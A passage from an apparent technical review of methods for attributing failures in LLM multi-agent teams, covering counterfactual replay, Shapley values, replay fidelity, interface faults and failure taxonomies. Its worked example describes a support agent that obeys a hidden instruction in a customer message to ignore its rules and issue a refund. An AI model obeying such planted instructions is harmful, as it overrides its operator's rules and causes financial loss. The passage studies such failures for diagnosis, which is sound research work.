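Xu and Gao also tested a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A word-counting classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall, but only because of the benchmark's mix of the two kinds of failure, and natural failures matter more to developers.

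Looking at many logs at once still doesn't show what caused a failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that 84.9% of successful attacks on AI agents arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled used that route, so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. To find out whether something caused a failure, someone has to change it and see whether the failure still happens.

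### Redrawing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents the diagnostic method most closely descended from COMA. COMA uses a critic to predict how an agent's alternative actions would have turned out, but Shah's method has the agent act again and runs the alternatives, as C3 does in training.

To test step k of a failed run, a program does the following:

1. It keeps every step before k exactly as recorded.
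2. It gives the agent at step k the same context and has it act again.
3. It lets the rest of the run continue, with later steps responding to the new action.
4. It repeats this K times and counts how many reruns fail.

The effect of step k is 1 (the recorded failure) minus the share of reruns that fail. If 12 of 20 reruns fail, the effect is 0.4. Shah reports a confidence interval with every effect, because a few reruns give only a rough estimate.

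Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call causes the harm, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

Suppose the agent would decide to refund in 60% of reruns, and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

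| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 0.4 |
| Decide to refund | 60% | 0.4 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the lookup has the same effect as redrawing the decision, even though nothing was wrong with the lookup. It also reruns every later step, including the decision, and 40% of the new decisions are good. Any harmless step before the decision would get the same score, so we can't locate the mistake from the size of the effect.

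### The point of commitment

Shah solves this by blaming the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last point at which acting again could still have saved the run. In the refund example, it is the decision.

The rule tends to blame the last agent that could have prevented the failure. If a drafter makes an error and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses it, rerunning the reviewer's step prevents the failure 90% of the time, so the rule blames the reviewer. The definition of the decisive step in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also identifies the reviewer, while the definition in Who&When identifies the drafter.

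In the failed run of the unit-mismatch team, redrawing the writer's message means running the whole team again, which succeeds 26% of the time. Redrawing only the calculator's response succeeds 20% of the time. The writer's message has the larger effect (0.26 versus 0.20), but the rule assigns blame to the calculator because the calculator acted last.

The step that gets blamed can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the support agent decides to give a refund but then refuses to issue it 2% of the time. With 20 reruns, the interval for the call that issues the refund would almost certainly include zero, and the rule would blame the decision. With 1,000 reruns, the interval would almost certainly exclude zero, and the rule would blame the call instead. Blaming the decision is more useful, so a developer should look at the size of the effects as well as the intervals.

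Subtracting the next step's effect from each step's effect avoids this problem because it removes the part that comes from redrawing later steps. In the original refund example, this leaves 0 for the lookup and 0.4 for the decision. For the writer and the calculator, it leaves 0.06 and 0.20, the same sizes as their sequential credits under COSAC and C3. But each difference combines the noise of two estimates, so it takes more reruns to measure.

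### Steps that fail only together

Redrawing one step at a time can't divide the blame when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah therefore also estimates Shapley values, treating each step of the run as a player. The program holds some steps at their recorded actions, redraws the rest, and measures how often the run fails.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model that fails only if both of the first two steps go wrong. The correct total for this model is 0.91, which implies each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If the program redraws both, the model fails in 9% of reruns. Holding one bad step raises this to 30%, and holding both raises it to 100%. The first step held therefore adds 0.21 and the second adds 0.70, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each step 0.455.

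Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the third. They add up to 0.909, very close to the correct total. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give the first step 0.91 and the second 0.70, which add up to 1.61.

The program estimates these values by adding steps in randomly chosen orders. It measures the failure rate again whenever the same group of steps comes up, because reusing an old measurement would make the results look more certain than they are.

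Replaying a real run raises a problem that may not show up in the artificial one. If the program holds fixed the call that issues the refund but redraws the decision, the agent may decide to refuse the refund and then issue it anyway. Such runs have the same flaw as Wolpert and Tumer's clamped records, since they describe events that could never happen.

Shah checked both methods only on artificial models with a known cause. On a model whose middle step was pivotal, redrawing found that step. The support-agent example uses simulated tools. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not how often the method would find the right step in a real team.

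### Inserting a better action

Other methods replay the run after replacing the suspect step with an action that a person or model thinks is better. *AgenTracer* uses these replays and deliberately injected faults to label failed runs and train a small model to find errors in logs. Shah describes its method as substituting a "gold" action, meaning one known to be right.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe three more methods. DoVer edits a plan or a message at a saved point in the run and resumes from there. REFLECT adds a repair message to the recorded conversation and lets the agent continue. CausalFlow replaces a step, then reruns the steps that follow or, if it can't, predicts the result.

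Redrawing a step shows whether the agent would usually have done better in that situation, while inserting a correction shows whether a better action would have helped. The difference matters most for an error that an agent always makes, because redrawing the step repeats the error.

Suppose the writer always sends "3" without a unit, and the calculator uses any unit it receives and otherwise follows its prompt's instruction to assume feet. The table shows how often each test would save the failed run, for the original team and for this one.

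| Change to the failed run | Original team | Team with fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the writer's message | 26% | 0% |
| Redraw the calculator's response | 20% | 0% |
| Replace the writer's message with "3 m" | 100% | 100% |
| Have the calculator assume metres | 100% | 100% |

For the team with fixed habits, every effect in Shah's method is zero, so the rule identifies no step as responsible. This result is still useful because it means the team would fail again on the same task, so a developer should look for the cause in the prompts or the message format rather than in an unlucky choice.

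Correcting either the writer's step or the calculator's step is enough to fix the run, so this test locates the error in both places. Under Who&When's rule, the writer would be responsible because it acted first. If the calculator also ignored stated units, changing the writer's message to "3 m" wouldn't help, and the test would identify only the calculator's step as the error.

A correction can also make a run succeed when the step it replaces didn't cause the failure. Replacing a team's last message with the right answer saves every run, even if the last agent only passed on what it received. Likewise, a hint at the first step can solve the whole task. For a fair test, the correction should contain only what the agent could have known at that point, which may be hard to ensure when the model writing it has already seen the right answer.

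REFLECT compares the real repair with two controls, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. If the controls save the run as often as the real repair does, the improvement may come from interrupting the agent.

*DCFA* simulates its corrections instead of running them. A model writes a corrected version of the log, and the method combines the corrected steps up to some point with the original steps after it. Another simulation estimates how the combined run would have ended. The method raised step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. But the original steps it keeps still respond to the original mistake, and Lu and colleagues found that models often misjudged how a run would have ended without one of its agents.

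### Whether the replay matches the run

All methods that rerun a team assume that the program has restored the situation in which the mistake happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the system at 24 points, restored it, and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

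The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies were identical byte for byte, and five runs restored from the same copy always matched.

The saved copy didn't include the position of the random number generator. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value (the seed), and the next number determined whether each tool call failed. Without a record of how much of the sequence the original run had already used, the restored runs started from the wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every restored run matched the original.

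A developer who only compared the five restored runs with each other would have found that they agreed perfectly and concluded that the replay was accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing a restored run with a separate continuation of the original and reporting how often they agree. None of the replay methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, *Who&When Pro*, DoVer and REFLECT, reports this rate.

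The divergence may not have mattered much for blame, because the program retried failed tool calls and so got the same final grade in all 24 cases. It is unknown whether a language model would have behaved differently. Redrawing, like C3, can also tolerate a different set of tool failures if each rerun gets its own. The five restored runs all had the same failures. If 20 reruns share their tool failures, they sample the agent's choices but not the variation in tool failures, so the confidence interval may be too narrow.

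Exact replay is even harder when the model runs on a provider's servers. People usually try to make a model repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. Shah notes that results still vary, for two connected reasons. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers also process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the calculation. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the message may then change too.

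Some recent models don't let users set the temperature. Shah found that a locally run model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, Shah's software measures how often a replayed action matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no figures for this, and they couldn't get exact replay on the one hosted service they tried.

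### Payments, emails and other lasting effects

Rerunning the support agent 20 times from its decision with a real payment system would issue about 12 more refunds. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves tools with lasting effects out of scope.

For some failures, a simulated tool is enough. In the refund example, the mistake is complete once the agent calls the refund tool, so the program can record the call, stop the rerun and count it as a failure without issuing a refund.

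Replaying a run is harder when later steps depend on responses to earlier ones. Suppose a purchasing agent emailed a supplier, and the supplier's reply led the team to order the wrong part. In a rerun, the agent may write a different email, and nobody knows how the supplier would have answered it. The developer could have a model write the reply, but the blame score would then depend partly on that model's guess.

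*Who&When Pro*, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, feeds stored tool results back to the agents and abandons a replay if something goes wrong. Stored results work well for rebuilding the start of a run, where the agents repeat their original actions. After a resampled step, agents may request something that isn't in the store. Dropping all those reruns would leave mostly the ones that resembled the original failure, which could make the step's effect look smaller than it was.

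Another approach is to repeat the recorded actions. Min and colleagues, whose work Pakhomov and Nijkamp also review, rebuilt 590 points in simulated app tasks this way. They checked that the program followed the same procedure each time, but not that it reached the same state.

The state agents work from can matter more than the conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on earlier fixes.

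If a mistake changed the state as well as the conversation, the replay has to start before the mistake to measure its full effect, because editing the message doesn't undo the change to the state.

### The cost in runs

Suppose a failed run has 20 steps, and a developer tests each step with 20 reruns. Redrawing step 1 means repeating 20 steps, redrawing step 2 means repeating 19, and so on, so one rerun for each step takes 210 steps in total. Twenty reruns for each take 4,200 steps, as many as 210 complete runs. Even then, if half the reruns for a step fail, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 30% to 70%.

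Because Shah's rule selects the latest step that matters, a developer can save work by starting at the end and moving backwards. If the point of commitment is step 15, the search covers only steps 20 to 15 and takes as much compute as 21 complete runs. But a developer who stops there won't learn whether an earlier step had a much larger effect.

A noisy score makes this search less reliable. If a language model judges the outcomes and mistakes 5% of failures for successes, every step after the point of commitment has an apparent effect of 0.05, and with enough reruns the search would stop at the last step of the run. Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can check, such as whether the agent called the refund tool.

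Shapley values require far more computation. With 50 random orders and 20 reruns for each group of steps, analyzing the same 20-step run would take about as much computation as 10,500 complete runs. Shah's program has a spending limit and calculates these values only on request.

To avoid the extra runs that replaying requires, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, train teams by penalising each role for the share of its own steps that caused a failure. A role with one step at fault out of five gets −0.2. Someone or something still has to decide from the existing trace which steps were at fault, which is the problem reruns were supposed to solve.

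A developer can also replay failed runs once and train a model on the labelled results, so that diagnosing a new failure takes only one reading of the log. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its labelled runs, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Part of its training data came from injected faults, though, and Xu and Gao's small models learned to detect traces of the injection instead of the mistakes. They didn't test AgenTracer's model, so it isn't clear whether it has the same weakness.

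## Faults in the connections between agents

Difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and value decomposition score agents' actions by varying them while holding the interface fixed. The interface includes the message formats, routing, shared memory, and rules for retrying and stopping. These methods therefore cannot assign blame to the interface, however accurate their estimates are. Most replay methods have the same limit, because they change a message and then rerun the team through the same interface.

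The limit is easy to see if the team reward is written as R(a, z), where a is the joint action and z is the interface. Agent i's difference reward is then

D_i = R(a, z) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by c_i, z)

Both terms of D_i contain the same z, so even its exact value, from a perfect critic or unlimited reruns, would not show how the team would do with a different z. This does little harm in training, where the program can change only the agents' policies. A developer repairing a team can also change the message format, which may be easier than changing how a model behaves.

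Work on diagnosis often defines failure attribution in a way that leaves out faults in the connections between agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, defines it as identifying "the responsible agents and critical steps". *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also lets the responsible component be a planning, orchestration or tool-use module, but exactly one component acts at each step, and the blame goes to one that acted. A message format can't be blamed under this definition because it never acts.

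Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose treating coordination as a layer of its own, separate from the agents and from the information they can reach. Their list of what belongs to it is a reasonable list of things to vary:

- what each agent accepts as input and produces as output
- which agents can send messages to which
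- who has the authority to decide
- when the agents synchronise, and how the system combines their outputs
- when a run stops, and what happens after an error

### A required unit field

In the unit-mismatch team, the writer sends a number without its unit. Suppose the developer adds one variable, a unit field, to the two-by-two table. Turning the field on requires every length to include its unit, and the calculator converts the length to whichever system it uses. The team is unchanged when the field is off.

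With the field on in the failed run, the calculator would have received "3 m", converted it to 9.84 feet and got the right answer. The interface's difference reward is therefore

D_z = R(metric, imperial, field off) − R(metric, imperial, field on) = 0 − 1 = −1

The agents' defaults don't appear in this calculation, so the interface gets the same score in every row of the earlier table:

| Writer's default | Calculator's default | Writer's score | Calculator's score | Interface's score |
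|---|---|---|---|---|
| metric | metric | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| imperial | imperial | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| imperial | metric | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| metric | imperial | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The field also raises the team's success rate from 26% to 100%, because all four joint actions now earn 1, and it removes the interaction term I. If each agent's default is the system it didn't use, I is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 with the field off and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 with it on. The calculation also works for an error the agents always make. If the writer always sends metric lengths and the calculator always assumes feet, both agents' COMA scores are 0, but the interface's score is still −1.

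As with any change to an earlier message, editing the log isn't enough, and the program has to rerun at least the calculator's step.

The interface also needs a default, which here is a format that requires units. The interface would have scored 0 if the developer had instead chosen the bare number as the default, or a format with an optional notes field that the writer left empty. Varying the interface therefore settles the dispute over the agents' defaults, but it requires the developer to choose another default.

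Another approach treats the interface as the work of an agent. Guo and colleagues train a workflow generator, a model that designs the team for each task and connects its parts. Because the connections are part of the generator's action, it can receive credit for them. But the penalty for faults counts only agents, tools and skills, not connections. A generator that had designed the unit-mismatch team would be penalized for the missing unit only if the writer or the calculator counted as faulty.

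### Other repairs that would have worked

The unit field isn't the only change to the team that scores −1. The developer could have added any of these:

- **A converter** that looks up each length in the drawing and rewrites it in feet before the calculator reads it.
- **A reviewer** that compares the answer with the drawing and has the calculator redo wrong answers.
- **A retry rule** that makes the calculator switch to the other unit system when its answer fails a test.

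Each would have turned the failed run into a success, provided the reviewer noticed the error. Changing the writer's or the calculator's choice would also have done so. An extra agent that replaced the team's final answer with the right one would also score −1, in this and every other failure. A developer could blame any number of missing components this way, so the score identifies sufficient repairs, not a unique cause.

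*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about labels. Existing benchmarks assume that each failure has one fixed attribution, while the paper's benchmark has experts annotate failures knowing that several attributions can be valid. Allowing several attributions seems right for the unit mismatch, but a developer still has to decide what to change.

Cost depends on how the repairs perform over many runs. The table is based on the assumptions that the writer always fills in the field correctly, the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the calculator then corrects them, and the retry rule's test is always right.

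| Repair | Success rate | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Required unit field | 100% | a few tokens per message |
| Converter to feet | 80% | one extra step in every run |
| Reviewer | 92.6% | a check in every run, and some repeated calculations |
| Retry in the other system | 100% | a test in every run, and a second calculation in 74% of runs |

The converter reaches only 80% because, in the other 20% of runs, the calculator assumes metric units and misreads the converted length. All four repairs score −1 in the failed run, so that score alone would not have distinguished them.

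The unit field has a less obvious drawback, which is that agents can fail by not following a strict format. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework in which a model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 53% of failures on one test set, 57% on another and about a fifth on a third. Qwen-2.5-14B is a small, old model, and current ones follow formats better. Still, if the writer left the field blank in 5% of messages and the program rejected those messages, the team's success rate would be 95%.

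*Maat* (2026) describes software that checks messages passed between agents for required fields and for consistency across several handoffs. A fixed rule can find a missing unit without a model call, but it can't find a wrong one, such as "3 ft" for a beam 3 metres long, unless the program has another source to check the measurement against.

Blame also depends on whether either agent departed from the specification. A requirement to use metric units points to the calculator, as before, while a requirement to state a unit with every length points to the writer. If the documentation includes neither requirement, both agents followed the specification, and the specification is incomplete. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier work showing that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component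 can't replace checking the whole system.

Repairs also differ in how many connections they protect. In the larger team with a cost estimator and a drawing agent, requiring a unit in the writer's message protects all three of its connections, while correcting the calculator protects only one. But every agent that reads the message has to handle the new format, so a broader repair can also break more things.

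These considerations can conflict. If the documentation requires metric and the calculator ignored it, the specification points to the calculator, but breadth points to the missing unit field. The specification is the better guide to who did something wrong. Breadth should usually count for more when the goal is to prevent the next failure, because another agent may misread a number without a unit.

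### What happens when only the structure changes

Adding a unit field to an invented team is bound to work. To find out whether structure matters this much in real teams, researchers have classified failures and run controlled comparisons.

The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from the analysis by Cemri and colleagues. It sorts failures into 14 modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.8% of failures were specification issues, 36.9% were misalignment between agents and 21.3% were task verification failures. These shares vary between versions of the taxonomy, and a language model labeled the full set of traces.

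Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying models. The figure is the sum of the first two categories, and it doesn't quite support that conclusion because the categories describe what went wrong, not which change would have prevented it. For example, one of the specification modes is "disobey task specification", and a better model might obey.

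The unit mismatch shows how loose the connection is. It fits two MAST failure modes, because the writer withheld information and the calculator failed to ask for clarification. A required field for the unit would have prevented both. Cemri and colleagues used MAST to guide development in two case studies and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions.

The possible faults also depend on how a team is connected. MAST is based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for agents that keep their state private. Some of its failure modes, such as "undiscovered capability", have no equivalent in MAST. It also lacks equivalents for three MAST modes that assume a shared process, including the loss of conversation history.

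Controlled comparisons are better evidence that structure causes failures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three companies. The agents in a team could work independently, report to an orchestrator, talk directly to each other, or do both of the last two. Tools, prompts and total computation were the same across all 260 configurations.

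A team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. On a planning task where each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The same structure can therefore cause success on one task and failure on another. Part of the effect arises because total computation was held equal, so a team had to divide the budget among its members.

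Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread, counting errors in the traces rather than failed tasks. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, which can check the agents' work before combining it. A statistical model based on such measurements explained about 37% of the variation in performance and picked the best structure for 87% of configurations it hadn't seen. The model is useful for designing a team, but it doesn't identify the cause of any one failure.

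Ao and colleagues (2026) formally describe a confound in comparisons like this. If two structures also differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length, nobody can tell whether a gain came from better coordination or from more information. The unit field has this problem, since it changes the format and also gives the calculator new information. The distinction hardly matters for a repair, because the writer already had the information and the old format didn't require the writer to include it, but it matters a great deal for any claim that one structure is better than another.

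Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their experiment around this criticism. They gave five team structures the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each response, with web search turned off. Each structure forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets that had closed after the model's training data ended. They predicted beforehand how each structure's errors would look, and the results went in the predicted direction for three of the five. But no difference between any two structures was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the results are weak evidence either way.

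Researchers have also varied the protocol, the set of rules by which agents find each other and exchange messages. *ProtocolBench* (2025) compared four protocols. In one scenario, the average success score ranged from 5.25 with ACP to 9.29 with A2A, on the benchmark's own scale. Average quality varied less, from 2.14 to 2.51. ANP ranked second on success but last on quality, so the protocol a developer would blame for a poor result depends on the measure.

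### Attribution over a causal graph

A different response to the problem keeps the log as it is but reads it as a graph, in which the connections between steps are explicit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, call their method CHIEF. A language model does all the work, in these stages:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and summarises what each agent saw, thought, did and produced.
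2. It links subtasks, agents and steps, recording which data passed from one step to another.
3. It writes a test for each subtask, with a goal and criteria for success, and works back from the last subtask to find the ones that fail.
4. It narrows the suspect steps down to the origin of the error.

In the last stage, the model classifies a fault as local if a step received valid inputs and produced a wrong output. If the error began earlier, the model checks for a planning-control fault, in which the agents repeat themselves without progress, and for a data-flow fault, which it traces to the first step that turned valid inputs into a bad result. It then discards errors that the team later corrected.

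When given the task's correct answer, CHIEF named the right agent in 77.6% of the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When and the right step in 29.3%. On the 126 failures from automatically designed teams, it named the right agent in 76.8% and the right step in 52.0%. FAMAS, which compares repeated replays of a task, found the right step in more of the Magentic-One failures (41.4%) but used about eight times as many tokens. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* later claimed higher step accuracy on Who&When.

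Giving the model the graph alone instead of the plain log raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One failures from 5.2% to 19.0% but cut agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra structure overloads the model unless the later stages guide it.

Despite the links in its graph, CHIEF still outputs the name of an agent. Its final prompt specifies "a single agent name" and a single step number. The benchmark requires this because its labels have the same form, so a method that correctly answered "the message format" would score zero. *CoLFA* (2026) uses the records of handoffs between agents more directly, but only to help find the decisive step. It does not treat the handoffs themselves as possible causes.

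CHIEF would have trouble with the unit mismatch even if its output could name a connection. The link between the two agents would record "3" leaving the writer and "3" reaching the calculator, so the connection would look sound. If the model classes "3" as a valid input, the fault is assigned to the calculator. If the model detects that the writer had the length in metres and dropped the unit, the data-flow rule assigns the fault to the writer. A better graph might settle which agent to blame, but blaming either one would not show the developer that the fix is to add a unit field.

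The method, though called counterfactual, also relies on a model to judge what an earlier error would have led to, instead of rerunning the team. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invented link in the graph could lead to a wrong diagnosis, and that they haven't tested the method on failures that build up from many small errors.

### When agents keep answering each other

Some failures have no decisive step because the agents repeat the same exchange until they run out of time or money. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

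CHIEF groups the repeated steps and checks whether the planner tried to adapt. In one example, a web-browsing agent finds that version 1 of something is out of date and provides a link to version 2, but the planner keeps sending it back to version 1, so the planner is responsible. In another, the planner asks for a 24-hour shop with self-service printing, and the browsing agent keeps ignoring "self-service" even after the planner points this out, so the browsing agent, as the executor, is responsible.

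The rule works well when one agent is plainly stuck. Suppose instead that a planner is prompted to accept lengths only in metres and to ask again otherwise, while the executor is prompted to report lengths exactly as they appear in the drawing, in this case 9.84 feet. The planner keeps asking for metres and the executor keeps replying "9.84 feet" until the run stops after ten rounds. Under the rule, the planner is to blame because it repeated a failed request. But the request was reasonable and the executor kept failing to meet it, so the executor looks responsible too.

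Changing one message may not help, because the next turn can undo the change:

| Change | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In round 5, the planner says feet are fine | The executor sends "9.84 feet", and the planner's prompt makes it ask for metres again | fails |
| In round 5, the executor asks whether feet will do | The planner asks for metres again | fails |
| In round 5, the executor sends "3 m" | The planner accepts it | succeeds |
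| The planner's prompt allows feet | The planner accepts the first reply | succeeds |
| The executor's prompt allows conversion | The executor sends "3 m" in round 1 | succeeds |
| The interface converts lengths to the requested unit | The planner receives "3 m" in round 1 | succeeds |

The first two rows assume that the planner follows its prompt strictly. A real model might accept the next reply because it had already agreed to feet, so a program would have to rerun the rest of the conversation to check. The message inserted in the third row would work equally well in any of the ten rounds, so it doesn't single out a step. It also works only because it breaks the executor's instructions. If a program resampled any one message instead, the agent would produce the same message and the score would be zero.

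The changes in the last three rows stay in force for the whole run, which is why the loop doesn't return. To diagnose a loop, a developer therefore has to change a prompt or a rule and rerun the conversation from the start, or at least from the first repetition. A rule limiting the conversation to three rounds would have saved seven rounds of computation but left the team without an answer, whereas a rule that sends the length to a conversion tool after the second identical exchange would have produced one.
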